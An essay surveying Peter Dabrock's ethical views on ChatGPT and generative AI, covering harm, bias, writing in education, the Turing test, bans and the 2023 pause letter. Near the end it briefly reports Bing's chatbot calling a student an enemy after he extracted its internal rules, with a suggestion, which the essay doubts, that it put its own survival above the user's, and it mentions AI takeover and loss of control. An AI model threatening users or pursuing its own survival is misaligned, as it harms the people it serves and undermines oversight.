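# Peter Dabrock on ChatGPT and generative AI

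## Who Peter Dabrock is and how he judges language models

Peter Dabrock (born 1964) is a German Protestant theologian and ethicist. He has been professor of systematic theology with a focus on ethics at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg since 2010 and chaired the German Ethics Council from 2016 to 2020, according to his entry in KrimDok, a bibliographic database in Tübingen. The council is an independent body of 26 experts that considers ethical questions raised by research, above all in the life sciences. The federal government and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, each propose half of its members. The council published an opinion on AI, *Mensch und Maschine*, in 2023, after Dabrock's time as chair.

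Dabrock also belongs to Plattform Lernende Systeme (the "Learning Systems Platform"), a network of AI experts that Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research founded in 2017 and has funded. Its nearly 200 members, from research, business and civil society, develop positions on the opportunities and problems of AI. According to the network's *KI verantwortlich gestalten*, its purpose includes helping Germany become a leading supplier of trustworthy AI. The network, which published Dabrock's main text on ChatGPT, therefore promotes AI as well as examining it.

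A large language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. During training, a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure adjusts the values slightly after each guess to improve the next one. Further training on sample answers and human ratings makes the model useful for conversation. In a white paper on these models, Plattform Lernende Systeme attributes their flexibility to combining large data sets, computing power and algorithms that work efficiently at scale.

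Most people first heard of the technology after the American company OpenAI presented its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to Duden's *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache*. Anyone could now type a question and get back an essay, a poem or a working program, so within weeks teachers, lawyers and newspaper columnists were discussing what had been a research topic. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Perspectives on AI* collected responses from several disciplines. The computer scientist Volker Tresp spoke of a milestone in AI research, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg discussed who owns machine-made works, and the communication scholar Christoph Neuberger wrote about democracy. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Dorothea Winter were harsher. They called chatbots "large, highly effective plagiarism machines without source citations" in an article for the newspaper WELT, summarised by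 bidt, a Bavarian research institute on digitalisation.

Dabrock contributed *Warum eine verantwortliche Gestaltung von Sprachmodellen nottut* (Dabrock, 2023), a short essay that also covers writing, education and bans, to the platform's series. His university's record lists the year of publication but not the month. The technology news site The Decoder republished the essay in English. He had already written about automation in *Prof. Peter Dabrock über ethische Dilemmata der Automatisierung* (Dabrock, 2017), published on the blog of Germany's national IT summit. In 2025 the Akademie für Politische Bildung in Tutzing published his *Fünf nach zwölf* ("Five past twelve"), a 19-page analysis of technology companies and political power. The journal AI and Ethics later published *Ethical perspectives on AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Hahn, Tretter and Dabrock, 2026), an article on AI systems that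 carry out complex tasks with little or no human involvement.

### The questions about harm

In his 2023 essay *Why a responsible design of language models is needed* (the platform's English version), Dabrock starts from the observation that life is mostly "gray on gray" and asks questions about harm rather than giving an overall verdict on language models. Do the systems cause unacceptable harm, and to everyone or to certain groups? Is the harm permanent, irreversible, very deep or mild, and is it material or ideational? He also asks whether the problem lies in the model almost regardless of how people use it, or only in certain applications, such as an automated medical diagnosis.

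He adds that the answers depend on how one expects the technology to develop and on how deeply an application intervenes. They also depend on whether one thinks technology can solve social problems or tends to make them worse, and on how one thinks it affects the way humans see themselves. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a present system and still judge it differently because they expect different systems to follow it.

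Dabrock gives the diagnosis example only half a sentence, so this paragraph applies his questions to it. Suppose a clinic lets a model read a patient's account of her symptoms and return a diagnosis that nobody checks. The patient bears the risk, and some patients bear more than others. If the medical texts in the training data describe heart attacks mainly as men experience them, the errors will affect women more often. The depth of the harm also varies within this application. A missed heart attack can kill, while a false alarm may mean a bad week and a second test.

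Injury, treatment costs and lost income are material harms. Dabrock does not define ideational harms, but they probably include losses of dignity, recognition or trust. Tabea Ott's 2025 dissertation on visibility in digital healthcare helps explain such harms. According to Tretter (2026), in *Von selbstreplizierenden Sonden zu konkreten Anwendungskontexten*, Ott shows how AI can disadvantage individuals or whole groups by making them invisible. Making people more visible does not necessarily solve the problem, because AI can also expose them in damaging ways. A patient whose complaint fits no pattern in the data would suffer from invisibility, and a patient whom a system marks as a risk based on indirect clues might suffer from exposure.

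It is harder to settle whether the fault lies in the model or in its use. In an interview by Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*, the Bremen computer scientist Rolf Drechsler warns of "hallucinations", plausible but invented facts such as a book that does not exist, and names medicine as one of the sensitive fields. A model tends to invent facts in every application, but the harm comes only when somebody acts on them. Dabrock's either-or is therefore better read as two factors that multiply, how often a model fails and how serious the consequences are. A physician who checks the output lowers the second factor, though perhaps by less than one would hope, because it is hard to trace how a neural network reached its answer.

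The word "automatically" also matters a great deal. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, regard AI agents as a new phase in the digital transformation of healthcare, distinct from conventional generative AI. Hahn and colleagues emphasize these systems' broad agency, their greater effect on human autonomy and the resulting closer entanglement of people with technology. In the terms of the 2023 essay, the depth of intervention has increased, so a judgement about a chatbot that only suggests a diagnosis does not carry over to an agent that also orders the tests.

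A host might ask the same model to draft an invitation to a summer party. If the model gets the date wrong, she can fix it before sending the invitation or correct it in a second message. The model may also address every guest as "you and your wife", which is a small ideational harm to a particular group and also easy to correct. Pasting the guest list, with its private addresses, into a company's service is the only step she cannot easily undo. Even so, none of these harms is nearly as serious as the missed heart attack, although the model and its flaws are the same.

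The questions sort these two cases well. They are less useful for harms that are trivial individually. One clumsy salutation does not matter, but the same slant in millions of letters might affect what people consider normal, and a test that is applied to one application at a time has no obvious way to account for that combined effect. Dabrock also does not say where "unacceptable" begins, or how to weigh a severe harm to a few people against a mild harm to many, so whoever uses the questions as a checklist still has to set the threshold.

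### Bias and the mirror

Dabrock gives more attention to bias than to any other harm. He writes that bias can enter when people program, train or use a model, and that the model can strengthen it. He thinks developers should reduce it as far as possible, but that nobody can remove it completely, because biases are also expressions of "attitudes toward life", and that nobody should try to. In his view, people must keep re-examining biases against the basic ethical and legal norms of human dignity, human rights and, "at least as desired in broad sections of many cultures", diversity. The results must not legitimise or promote stigma and discrimination. He counts achieving this, technically and organisationally, among the greatest challenges ahead.

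The claim that some bias will always remain covers more than engineering flaws. When a user asks whether to move her frail father into a care home, an answer can lean towards family duty or towards her own life and career. Even an answer that gives both sides equal space takes the position that the choice is hers and both options are respectable. More data would not make the answer neutral. Better data would, however, improve a model that underestimates women's heart attacks, because that question has a correct answer.

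Dabrock uses the word "bias" for both, but if certain biases ought to stay, "as little as possible" cannot be the goal for all of them. The two English versions also differ on what ought to stay. In the platform's text, the biases themselves should stay. In The Decoder's text, Dabrock calls biases expressions of attitudes and says that "these should not be completely erased", where "these" most naturally refers to the attitudes. The second wording gives the more coherent position, which is to remove factual distortions and whatever degrades people, and leave room for differing outlooks.

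Dabrock applies dignity and human rights without qualification, but diversity is subject to the proviso about what many cultures want. A developer could therefore not cite local opinion to defend a model that treats an ethnic group as inferior. His wording gives local opinion more weight in deciding how much variety of lifestyle or belief a model should present favourably.

An obvious objection is that these norms rule out the worst attitudes but settle little else. A model's answer about assisted suicide might stress a dying person's right to decide, or the duty to protect people who feel they are a burden. Supporters of both answers appeal to human dignity, so that norm doesn't determine which attitude may stay in the model, in what proportion, or who decides.

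The essay contains an answer, though not in the passage on bias. Dabrock says at the outset that society must explore the "corridor" of responsible use in a way that is both criteria-based and participatory, and at the end that he wants to take everyone along as far as possible. Together, these statements imply that the criteria set limits no majority may cross, and that the people affected work out what they want within those limits. On assisted suicide, which the concept of dignity could not settle, they might agree that a model should set out both positions and the law, recommend neither position, and direct a person in distress to human help.

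That is a reasonable answer to which attitudes may stay, but a weaker one to who decides. Dabrock names no forum, no method for choosing participants and no stage of development at which their view would bind a company. People who leave few traces in the training data may well be the ones who do not turn up to a consultation. The essay also does not mention the companies that make these choices in practice. *Fünf nach zwölf* comes closer to addressing this. According to Tretter, Dabrock there analyses how figures such as Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg use political networks to influence decisions, and technological and economic resources to shape public opinion in favour of their allies. He still argues for holding on to democratic self-determination. This gives a reason why participation matters, but he still does not describe a mechanism for it.

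Dabrock also expects language models to mirror society, revealing and reinforcing its divisions "in a distorting but nevertheless unmasking way", as social media already do. Nida-Rümelin and Winter similarly observe that chatbots pick up phrases from certain contexts and reproduce them, and on that basis they raise the charge of plagiarism. Dabrock treats this dependence on human writing as a way to learn about people. For example, if a model keeps making the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, it has picked up that pattern from human writing.

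Dabrock's comparison of a language model to a mirror has limits, some of which he acknowledges by calling the mirror "distorting". A model reflects the people who write a great deal in the languages that dominate its data, and developers then adjust its answers to their own rules. A slanted answer may come from society, from the selection of texts or from the adjustment, and the answer alone does not show which. Anyone who wants to use a model as evidence about society has to separate these causes first. The comparison also fails to capture Dabrock's worry about reinforcement, because a mirror does not change the person in front of it, and he worries that people will absorb the output they read.

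### What is theological about it

Dabrock's essay contains very little overt theology and does not appeal to God, the Bible or the church. Other Protestants argued differently the same year. In the November lecture *ChatGPT verstehst Du mich* (2023), a member of the leadership of the Evangelische Landeskirche in Württemberg wanted to bring the ethical questions of AI into public debate in the light of biblical tradition. Many theologians ground human dignity in the belief that God created humans in his own image. Dabrock may do so elsewhere, but here he calls dignity and human rights ethical and legal norms without giving them a theological basis. A secular reader in Germany can find the norm of human dignity in the first article of the constitution.

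Max Tretter's survey of books from German-speaking theology on particular applications of AI gives examples of openly theological arguments about AI. Tretter works at the Erlangen chair for ethics and is Dabrock's co-author. He finds that the books concentrate on healthcare and weapons, and he discusses the more fundamental literature separately in *Theologische Ethik und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In the weapons debate, Nicole Kunkel argues that handing lethal decisions to machines comes close to using violence without bearing guilt, and criticises this as what Dietrich Bonhoeffer called "cheap grace", forgiveness that requires nothing of the sinner. Wolfgang Engelhardt draws on theological traditions to make the protection of life the highest good. He concludes that autonomous weapons may be preferable to human soldiers, so the burden of proof lies with those who demand a ban.

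Kunkel and Engelhardt thus both argue theologically but reach very different conclusions. A religious foundation does not by itself determine how someone judges a technology, and Dabrock's conclusions are little weaker without one. Tretter also concedes that the line between theological and other ethics is fluid. Dabrock's interest in how machines affect the human self-image, and in whether harm falls on particular groups, fits a theologian well, but many secular philosophers share it.

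A secular reader can therefore adopt the questions about harm, the limits on bias and the call for participation unchanged. The same is true of the later work on agents, in which Hahn and colleagues examine transparency, justice and fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility and accountability, and privacy. They use "wide reflective equilibrium", a method from secular moral philosophy. It involves comparing judgements about particular cases with general principles and with background theories about people and society, and revising any of them until they fit together. The background theories can include convictions about creation, but non-believers can leave these out.

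## Writing, education and unequal access to good texts

### Letters, seminar papers and the self

Dabrock thinks language models could put the "basal cultural technique of individual writing" under massive pressure. A cultural technique (*Kulturtechnik*) is a basic learned practice, such as reading or writing, on which a culture depends. In one paragraph of the 2023 essay, he argues that independent writing helps people become self-aware, and that a complex society needs self-aware people. Because language models can now do the exercises in which students have practised writing, he concludes that people must practise and internalise independent writing in a different way.

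Dabrock concedes that universities can hardly avoid giving up survey essays and introductory seminar papers, because these mostly document basic knowledge and ChatGPT produces them easily. He also concedes that nobody needs to proclaim the end of the modern "subject" because of this. "Subject" is the philosophical term for a person who experiences herself as the source of her own thoughts and actions.

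Dabrock supports the link between writing and the self with a recent suggestion that the individual subject and the letter-writing literature of Romanticism helped to create each other, but he does not name anyone who made it. The idea is plausible, because someone who writes to a friend about her own feelings has to find words for them and imagine how the friend will take them. But a connection in the decades around 1800 does not show that writing is necessary for having a self. Socrates wrote nothing, and most contemporaries of the Romantics wrote few letters or none, but presumably they had selves too. Conversation, prayer and arguments with one's parents may help to form a self in some of the same ways.

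A weaker claim would be enough for his conclusion. Writing is slow, people can do it alone, and it leaves a record that the writer may later disagree with. A society can have good reason to protect such a practice even if some people manage without it.

The history also supports the concessions better than the worry. If personal letters formed the modern self, then survey essays, in which students report what others have found, were never the main place where that happened. A model that writes letters to friends would be a bigger threat than one that writes seminar papers, but Dabrock does not discuss letter-writing models. The best defense of the worry is probably that a seminar paper is the longest text many students ever write on their own, so those who don't learn to sustain a thought there may never learn to.

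### Who stands behind a text

Lukas Ohly, a theologian who has also written a book on the ethics of ChatGPT, takes the reader's perspective in his chapter in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, edited by Holischka, Kreisbeck and colleagues (2026). He argues that a text's validity arises when people examine the reasons together, regardless of how the text was produced. For example, a student who wants to know whether she can claim housing benefit or must first apply for a student grant may get the same correct answer from a well-informed person, a website and a language model, and she can check each of them against the regulation.

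A person who answers a student's question asks her to accept the answer and shares responsibility for getting it right. A language model takes on no such responsibility. It does not mean what it produces, nobody can convince it of anything, and it keeps replying until the user closes the program.

Ohly connects this with the "death of the author", a phrase from the French critic Roland Barthes. Barthes regarded the author who fixes a text's meaning as a modern idea, a product of the cult of genius, and left it to the reader to decide what the text means. Michel Foucault saw the author as a device that publishers and other institutions use to restrict what people can say. Dabrock agrees with them that the individual who speaks in a text has a history, but he wants to protect that individual, while Foucault wanted to be free of it. The history does not settle which of them is right. Ohly does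 not go as far as Foucault, because he fears that companies with secret algorithms and data could take over the power the author used to have.

His remedy is to read with other people. When a lecturer and her students discuss a machine-written treatise, no author takes responsibility for the text, but they can still work out which of its claims are sound, provided they trust one another to read seriously. Ohly thinks this cannot happen when a chatbot is the only discussion partner, because the trust is not mutual. That seems too strict. The student with the housing question could check the regulation alone, although she would still rely on other people to apply it as she reads it.

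If Ohly is right, a university could give up papers written alone and keep much of their value in seminars. But seminars need people who can commit to a claim and defend it, and writing a paper under their own name is one of the few times nineteen-year-olds have to do that. This is a better argument for independent writing than the Romantic letter, and Dabrock could adopt it.

Hannah Bleher and Matthias Braun, who work on social ethics at the Protestant theology faculty in Bonn, argue in the German higher-education magazine *Forschung & Lehre* (2023) that debates about cheating, jobs and machine consciousness overlook the patterns of social recognition in the training data, meaning who counts in a society and as what. When a user asked for a nice poem about Donald Trump, ChatGPT advised against it, but it wrote one about Joe Biden. Bleher and Braun leave open whether that preference is good,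 but they object that the public can neither inspect nor negotiate it.

Bleher and Braun borrow the term "epistemic injustice" from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. It covers people who lack the means to understand or name their own experience, and people whose experience others do not take seriously. The idea is relevant to Dabrock's argument about the self, although Bleher and Braun do not apply it to him. A young man whose background hardly appears in a model's training data might ask the model to put his life story into words and get the words other people use for theirs. He could write every day with such help and still lose something, so more practice would not be enough.

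### What researchers have measured

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tested what happens when people write essays with a language model. They divided 54 participants into three groups of 18, which used a language model, a search engine or no tools. Each group wrote in three sessions, on topics from the SAT, an American university entrance test. In a fourth session, 18 participants returned and swapped conditions, so that model users wrote unaided and unaided writers used the model. The sessions took place over four months. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and calculated how strongly signals at different points influenced one another, which they call connectivity.

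Brain connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker with a search engine and weakest with the model. Model users reported the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after finishing. By the third session, according to Kosmyna and colleagues, they were mostly copying and pasting. After the swap, former model users still showed weaker connectivity in some frequency bands. People who had first written unaided remembered more when they switched to the model, which suggests that order matters and that students might do well to learn to write before they get the tool.

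These results are less certain than their fame suggests. In their comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. They also object that Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how it corrected for that number. At the usual five percent threshold, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 "significant" results by chance alone. Lower connectivity might also reflect a different strategy or less motivation. The search-engine group quoted its essays about as well as the group without tools, which does not fit the idea that each additional bit of outside help weakens memory.

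The finding on ownership is the closest to Dabrock's concern but also the easiest to explain away. Stanković and colleagues observe that the interviewers asked about perceived authorship, so the answers may simply describe who produced what. A participant who pasted in half an essay and said that half of it was hers was reporting correctly, and we can learn little from her answer about her sense of herself.

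*PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on how much thinking they hand over to AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent far less time on problems that AI could easily do for them, and they did persistently worse on later supervised tests of what they had retained. This was not an experiment, and other things in students' lives changed during the same years. Still, a supervised test is stronger evidence than a feeling of ownership, and this analysis has far more observations.

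Students may not correct the habit on their own. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' use of generative AI, found that neither academic seniority nor experience with the tools automatically led to more responsible use. The study also raises the hypothesis, not yet confirmed, that people who delegate thinking become less able to do it and therefore delegate more.

Together these studies support fairly well the view that students learn less when a model does their exercises, but none of them measured personality. Kosmyna's participants wrote only a handful of essays, and the tutoring data concern the retention of school material, which a person can forget without becoming less self-aware. To test Dabrock's claim, researchers would have to follow students for years, some of whom write a great deal unaided and some hardly at all, and compare how well they can explain and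 revise their own convictions. They would also have to agree on how to measure a self-aware personality, which is perhaps harder.

### The first-year paper

The following example is not Dabrock's. A first-year theology student has to write ten pages on whether Luther's 1520 tract on Christian freedom supported the peasants who revolted in 1525. She reads the tract, sees that the peasants also appealed to freedom, and begins a paper arguing that Luther inspired them. On page six, she returns to the passages about inner freedom and realises that they don't fit her argument. She has to cut three pages and change her thesis. She also learns to use a library and write footnotes, but the useful part is discovering through her own writing that she was wrong. A language model would have written ten competent pages for her in a morning, without her having to make that discovery.

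An oral defence would preserve her responsibility for the claim. The lecturer can ask why she relied on one passage and ignored another, and a student who has never thought about those choices will struggle. But a diligent student can prepare in an evening to answer questions about a machine-written paper, and a shy one may do badly when questioned on a paper she wrote herself. Supervised drafting preserves page six better. Students write over several afternoons in a room with the sources but no model, and the lecturer comments on the changes between drafts. The students lose the long solitary reading, and the sessions are hard on those with jobs or children. Both methods also take staff time. Questioning 60 students for 20 minutes each takes 20 hours.

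The German Ethics Council discussed the same problem at an online event on 13 December 2023, transcribed in Deutscher Ethikrat's *KI im Klassenzimmer* (2023). Doris Weßels, a professor of business informatics in Kiel, had redesigned the examination in one of her courses soon after ChatGPT appeared, assessing the process, the product and an oral presentation. Unlike Dabrock, she did not expect the term paper to disappear, because in her view everything depends on the assignment.

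Her students could use AI, and she gave credit for choosing the tools well. She compared their new role to that of the head of a writing factory, who designs the production and is responsible for it but no longer has to take part in it. This skill is useful, and employers will pay for it. But it is not the independent writing that Dabrock wants to save, and the theology student could do this job very well without ever reaching page six.

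Judith Simon, a member of the council, offered the criterion that delegating to AI should expand, not reduce, people's ability to act, which the council also calls "authorship". An experienced historian who has AI write a summary saves an afternoon, but a first-year student who has never written one misses the chance to learn how. By this criterion, the same request to the same model can be right for one person and wrong for the other, so a single rule for the whole university would be a mistake.

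Felicitas Macgilchrist, a professor of digital education in Oldenburg, cited a November 2023 survey in which 68 percent of German pupils, trainees and students said they used ChatGPT or similar tools. Most said they used them for help with structure, rewording, proofreading or explanations, and comparatively few admitted handing in generated text as their own work. People tend to under-report cheating, so the number who did so was probably higher. Macgilchrist also said that nobody reads or writes anything any more if pupils let a model write and teachers let a model grade.

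### The flood of text and the "literary crumbs"

Dabrock also expects a flood of machine-made text, which he thinks could create a new social inequality as well as a problem of managing one's time. The better-off would still be inspired by texts that humans write, while people with less money and education would have to settle for "the literary crumbs generated by ChatGPT". This assumes that machine text is worse and that human text will become something people have to pay for.

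Dabrock expected that models with far more data would produce texts that simulate human activity and would "pass the usual forms of the Turing test". The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both of which try to appear human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is the human.

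Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students and 158 participants from an online panel. Interrogators chatted with both witnesses at once for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Over 1,023 games, they took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The rate was 56 percent for Meta's LLaMa-3.1 and 23 percent for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, partly because some interrogators thought ELIZA was too rude to be an AI.

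Dabrock's prediction came true about two years after he wrote, but the models did this well only when instructed to play a particular character. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 percent. A page of instructions made the difference here, whereas Dabrock had expected more data to do so.

Those instructions also show why the test does not settle whether machine text is any good, which is what someone choosing between a human columnist and a machine wants to know. They described a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who leaves out full stops and apostrophes and mostly answers in fewer than five words, so the model passed as a human by writing worse than it could. Most interrogators made small talk, only 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning, and a witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen say the test measures humanlikeness.

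A direct test of the "crumbs" metaphor would give readers human and machine texts of the same kind, without saying who wrote them, and ask which they would rather keep reading. School marks are a weaker test, but they don't suggest that machine texts are crumbs. Kosmyna and colleagues report that in the fourth session of their essay experiment, the people who had just been given the model scored mostly above average. However, essays written with the model were much more alike than those written without tools. *PAUSE* mentions a similar result for novice designers, whose work varied less when they used an image generator. A reader may therefore find nothing wrong with one machine text, but someone who reads mostly machine texts gets little variety, and Dabrock's metaphor fits that second case better.

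Readers also care who wrote a message, whatever its quality. According to *PAUSE*, researchers found in 2023 that AI-drafted email replies were more polished and more positive, but recipients who suspected AI trusted the sender less. Ohly describes a student who writes to her lecturer about an idea from a lecture, gets a long, noncommittal reply, and begins to wonder whether they are discussing the same thing. Ohly fears that a flood of such texts will leave less room for the trust on which shared understanding depends. This harm does not follow income in the way Dabrock expects, because professors receive such texts too.

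The assumption about price is only partly convincing. Public libraries lend human writing for little or nothing, and the classics are free online. The assumption is more plausible for new writing. A local newspaper has to pay its reporters, and if free websites fill up with generated articles, reporting by people could end up behind a paywall. Readers who cannot tell human writing from generated text would also need a publisher they trust to confirm that a person wrote it, and the better-off may end up paying for that assurance.

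At the Ethics Council's event, Weßels raised almost the opposite concern about inequality. ChatGPT had a free version and a much more capable paid one, so pupils from richer families would have the better tool. She wanted everyone in education to have access to the same high-quality model. The state of Saxony-Anhalt had already given its teachers a system that included the paid version. Her concern and Dabrock's can both be justified, since a family may lack good books as well as good software, but they call for different spending. Buying licences for every child would address Weßels's concern without improving access to good texts, which was Dabrock's.

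Dabrock offers a general remedy, writing that social divisions can be avoided if society quickly re-examines familiar practices, above all in education, and adapts to the new possibilities. Macgilchrist described how this can work in a classroom. The teacher runs a chatbot on the board, and the pupils ask it about something they know well, such as football or Harry Potter, so that they can notice the errors and gaps themselves. In one of her examples, a student asked for the history of geometry. The answer was detailed and contained no mistakes, but it included no women mathematicians until somebody asked what was missing.

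## Responsibility, bans and existential risk

### The argument from omissions

Dabrock calls on schools and universities to adapt to language models. At the end of the 2023 essay, he argues that nobody should demonise the models or generally ban them, because people are responsible for what they fail to do as well as for what they do. He thinks only quick adaptation can prevent social division, so the omission he has in mind is probably a failure to adapt. A school authority that bans chatbots but leaves its examinations unchanged would still have the harder work of adapting to do.

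Dabrock wants people to watch the models' development soberly and shape it courageously, "with promotions and demands", rather than impose a ban. The phrase is probably a translation of *Fördern und Fordern* ("support and demand"), the slogan of Germany's welfare reforms in the early 2000s, under which jobseekers received help and had to show effort in return. Dabrock does not say who should receive the support or face the demands. A government that followed his approach might pay for teacher training and require companies to test a model before selling it to schools.

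Treating a ban as a culpable omission requires the further premise that people lose something worth having, but the essay describes many possible harms and hardly any benefits. By contrast, *ChatGPT and language models* (2023), a press release from Dabrock's colleagues at acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, lists better search engines, help with journalists' research and suggestions to doctors on diagnosis and treatment. If a model would have helped a country doctor recognise a patient's rare disease, a ban harms that patient without her ever knowing it.

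But the principle that we are responsible for what we fail to do also applies to a government that lets companies train ever more powerful models. If things go badly, the government is responsible for not having stopped them. Drug regulators face the same problem. If they delay a drug, they share responsibility for the patients it would have saved, and if they approve it early, they share responsibility for not having waited. To choose, they need to know more than that omissions count. They need to know how well the drug works, what its side effects are and whether those go away. Under Dabrock's principle, doing nothing is no longer an excuse, but the principle is not enough to decide whether to shape a technology or stop it.

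In *Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar*, an introduction to AI for the civil-rights organisation Humanistische Union, Stefan Hügel uses the idea of responsibility to argue for early restraint. He quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who in 1979 asked people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. Hügel concedes that Jonas was probably not thinking of AI, but says people would have to apply the principle before they lose control of AI's development.

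His example is weak. Microsoft's Bing chatbot called a Munich student an enemy after reports that he had got it to reveal its internal rules, and Hügel suggests that it placed its own survival above the user's. But a program trained on human stories can produce a threat like that without wanting to survive. His point about timing holds without the example, since a duty to act is of little use once nobody can act.

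### Who answers for ChatGPT

The platform's English text ends with the hope that ChatGPT "can be made responsible". In the version The Decoder published, Dabrock concludes that it "can be held accountable". Read literally, both endings place responsibility on the chatbot itself, which would be strange, because a court can fine OpenAI but cannot punish ChatGPT.

The title of the German original suggests a different reading. Dabrock refers there to *verantwortliche Gestaltung* (responsible design), so "responsible" describes what people do with the models. German also has a verb, *verantworten* (to answer for something), with no neat English equivalent, and both translations might come from a phrase of that kind. In the sentence before the ending, too, individuals and society do the shaping.

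Alexander Jungkunz reported in the newspaper Nürnberger Nachrichten on 24 April 2023 that Dabrock feared "the disappearance of the author" as unreliable machine texts spread. According to Jungkunz's paraphrase, this is a problem because an author stands for accountability. The fear would make no sense if a language model could take over the author's responsibility along with the writing. So responsibility lies with people, although Dabrock does not divide it among the company that trains a model, the newspaper that prints its output and the reader who passes it on.

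The translations also differ on bans. In the platform's text, society should not "generally" ban language models, while The Decoder's text omits "generally". The platform's wording leaves room to ban particular uses, which fits better with Dabrock's question of whether the danger lies in the model or only in certain applications. For example, a parliament could ban the use of language models for medical diagnosis without a physician but still allow people to use them to draft party invitations.

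### The six-month pause

Dabrock rejected a ban before the most famous call for a halt was published. The acatech press release that quotes him and links to the full German contributions is dated 10 February 2023. The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" is dated 22 March and drew wide public attention about a week later. Its signatories asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, during which an independent body was to develop safety protocols. They described a race to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

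The letter left ChatGPT and GPT-4 in use, so a person could reject a general ban and still sign it. In the article by Jungkunz, Dabrock said he did not want to accuse the letter's worldly-wise signatories of believing that every programmer would stop work for six months because they asked. He took the call for a moratorium as a signal to science, business, politics, schools and the public to realise what they had in their hands and "forge powerful alliances" to keep the ability to shape the technology as early as possible.

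That is a judgement about what the signatories could achieve and what they meant. Dabrock did not say whether a pause would be right if governments could enforce one. Jungkunz adds that Dabrock was not calling for a stop to AI, which was hardly possible anyway, but this is the journalist's summary and concerns AI as a whole. According to the same article, Ute Schmid, a professor of cognitive systems in Bamberg, also thought a halt was unrealistic but signed anyway, because she wanted researchers, companies and politicians to debate what people expect of AI at work, in schools and in medicine, and what the law should regulate.

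Dabrock's tone had also changed since February. In the essay he had written cautiously about disruption, "if one wants to speak of" it. By April he was calling language models an *Epochenbruch*, a break between eras, and he expected malicious people to flood the public with fake text, images and video that would be hard to check. He wanted everyone who teaches to learn immediately how to shape the change. His urgency was now close to the letter's, but he drew a different practical conclusion.

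The media scholar Roberto Simanowski made a case for the pause in *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (2023), an essay for the monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik. He reads the letter as a lesson from social media. Facebook's managers pushed their product faster than they could understand its social risks, and when politicians questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, he repeatedly cited the network's complexity and how slowly people were coming to understand it. A pause would let regulators catch up before a product is everywhere. That would be much easier than repairing the damage later, but only if six months were enough to write any rules, which is doubtful.

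Andreas Krause and Alexander Ilic, who lead the AI Center at ETH Zurich, opposed the pause in ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*. Krause doubted that anyone could enforce it against such large commercial and strategic interests. He also found it hard to define what a pause should restrict without distorting competition. Developers could continue in secret, making it almost impossible for outsiders to learn what data a model had been trained on and what flaws it had inherited.

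Secrecy is a real drawback of a pause, but Krause conceded that there were already signs of it without one. Ilic objected that the reliability of the models then in use was still in serious question and needed more research. The pause would have permitted that research, since it covered only systems beyond GPT-4. His stronger point was that auditing old models is not enough and that researchers must also train new ones in the open, though much of that work could have continued below the threshold. Enforcement is the harder objection, because a company that stops while its rivals continue gives up its lead and makes nobody safer. A pause therefore needs some way of checking who is training what.

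Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mocked the letter by imagining that the Catholic Church had imposed a six-month moratorium on the printing press in 1440. Simanowski calls the comparison dubious because the slant of a printed book depends on its author, whereas a language model has the same slant wherever people use it. He cites GPT-3, which was trained mainly on American data and whose summary of an Australian bill for stricter gun laws included a warning about losing the right to self-defence. If he is right, the months before release matter more for a language model than they did for the printing press.

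Simanowski also reports a criticism from the opposite side, that talk of a future struggle between humans and machines distracts from present injustices. These critics, among them the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, want companies to disclose where their training data come from, and object to the low pay of the workers in the Global South who label the data. A pause in training would not stop a parliament from dealing with either problem. The criticism is really about politicians' attention, which is limited.

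### Extinction and loss of control

An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Dabrock mentions neither possibility in the 2023 essay, and his comments to Jungkunz are about false information, education and authorship. It is unclear whether he has since taken a position on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task) or on the October 2025 call to prohibit its development.

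Hügel quotes a one-sentence statement from 2023 in which prominent experts rank the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In the interview with ETH News, Krause was annoyed that people mixed serious risks such as misinformation with the "science fiction" of machines taking over, but he gave no reason why a takeover could not happen. Dabrock's colleague Tretter wrote in 2026 that artificial general intelligence did not exist and perhaps never would, but only in passing, while introducing a series of science fiction novels. Neither Krause's view nor Tretter's is evidence of what Dabrock thinks.

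One can still apply Dabrock's questions about harm to the claim, though he might answer them differently. Extinction is permanent and affects everyone. Loss of control could leave people healthy and well fed while machines made every important decision. The harm would then be largely ideational in Dabrock's terms, an irreversible loss of self-determination that a count of deaths would not include.

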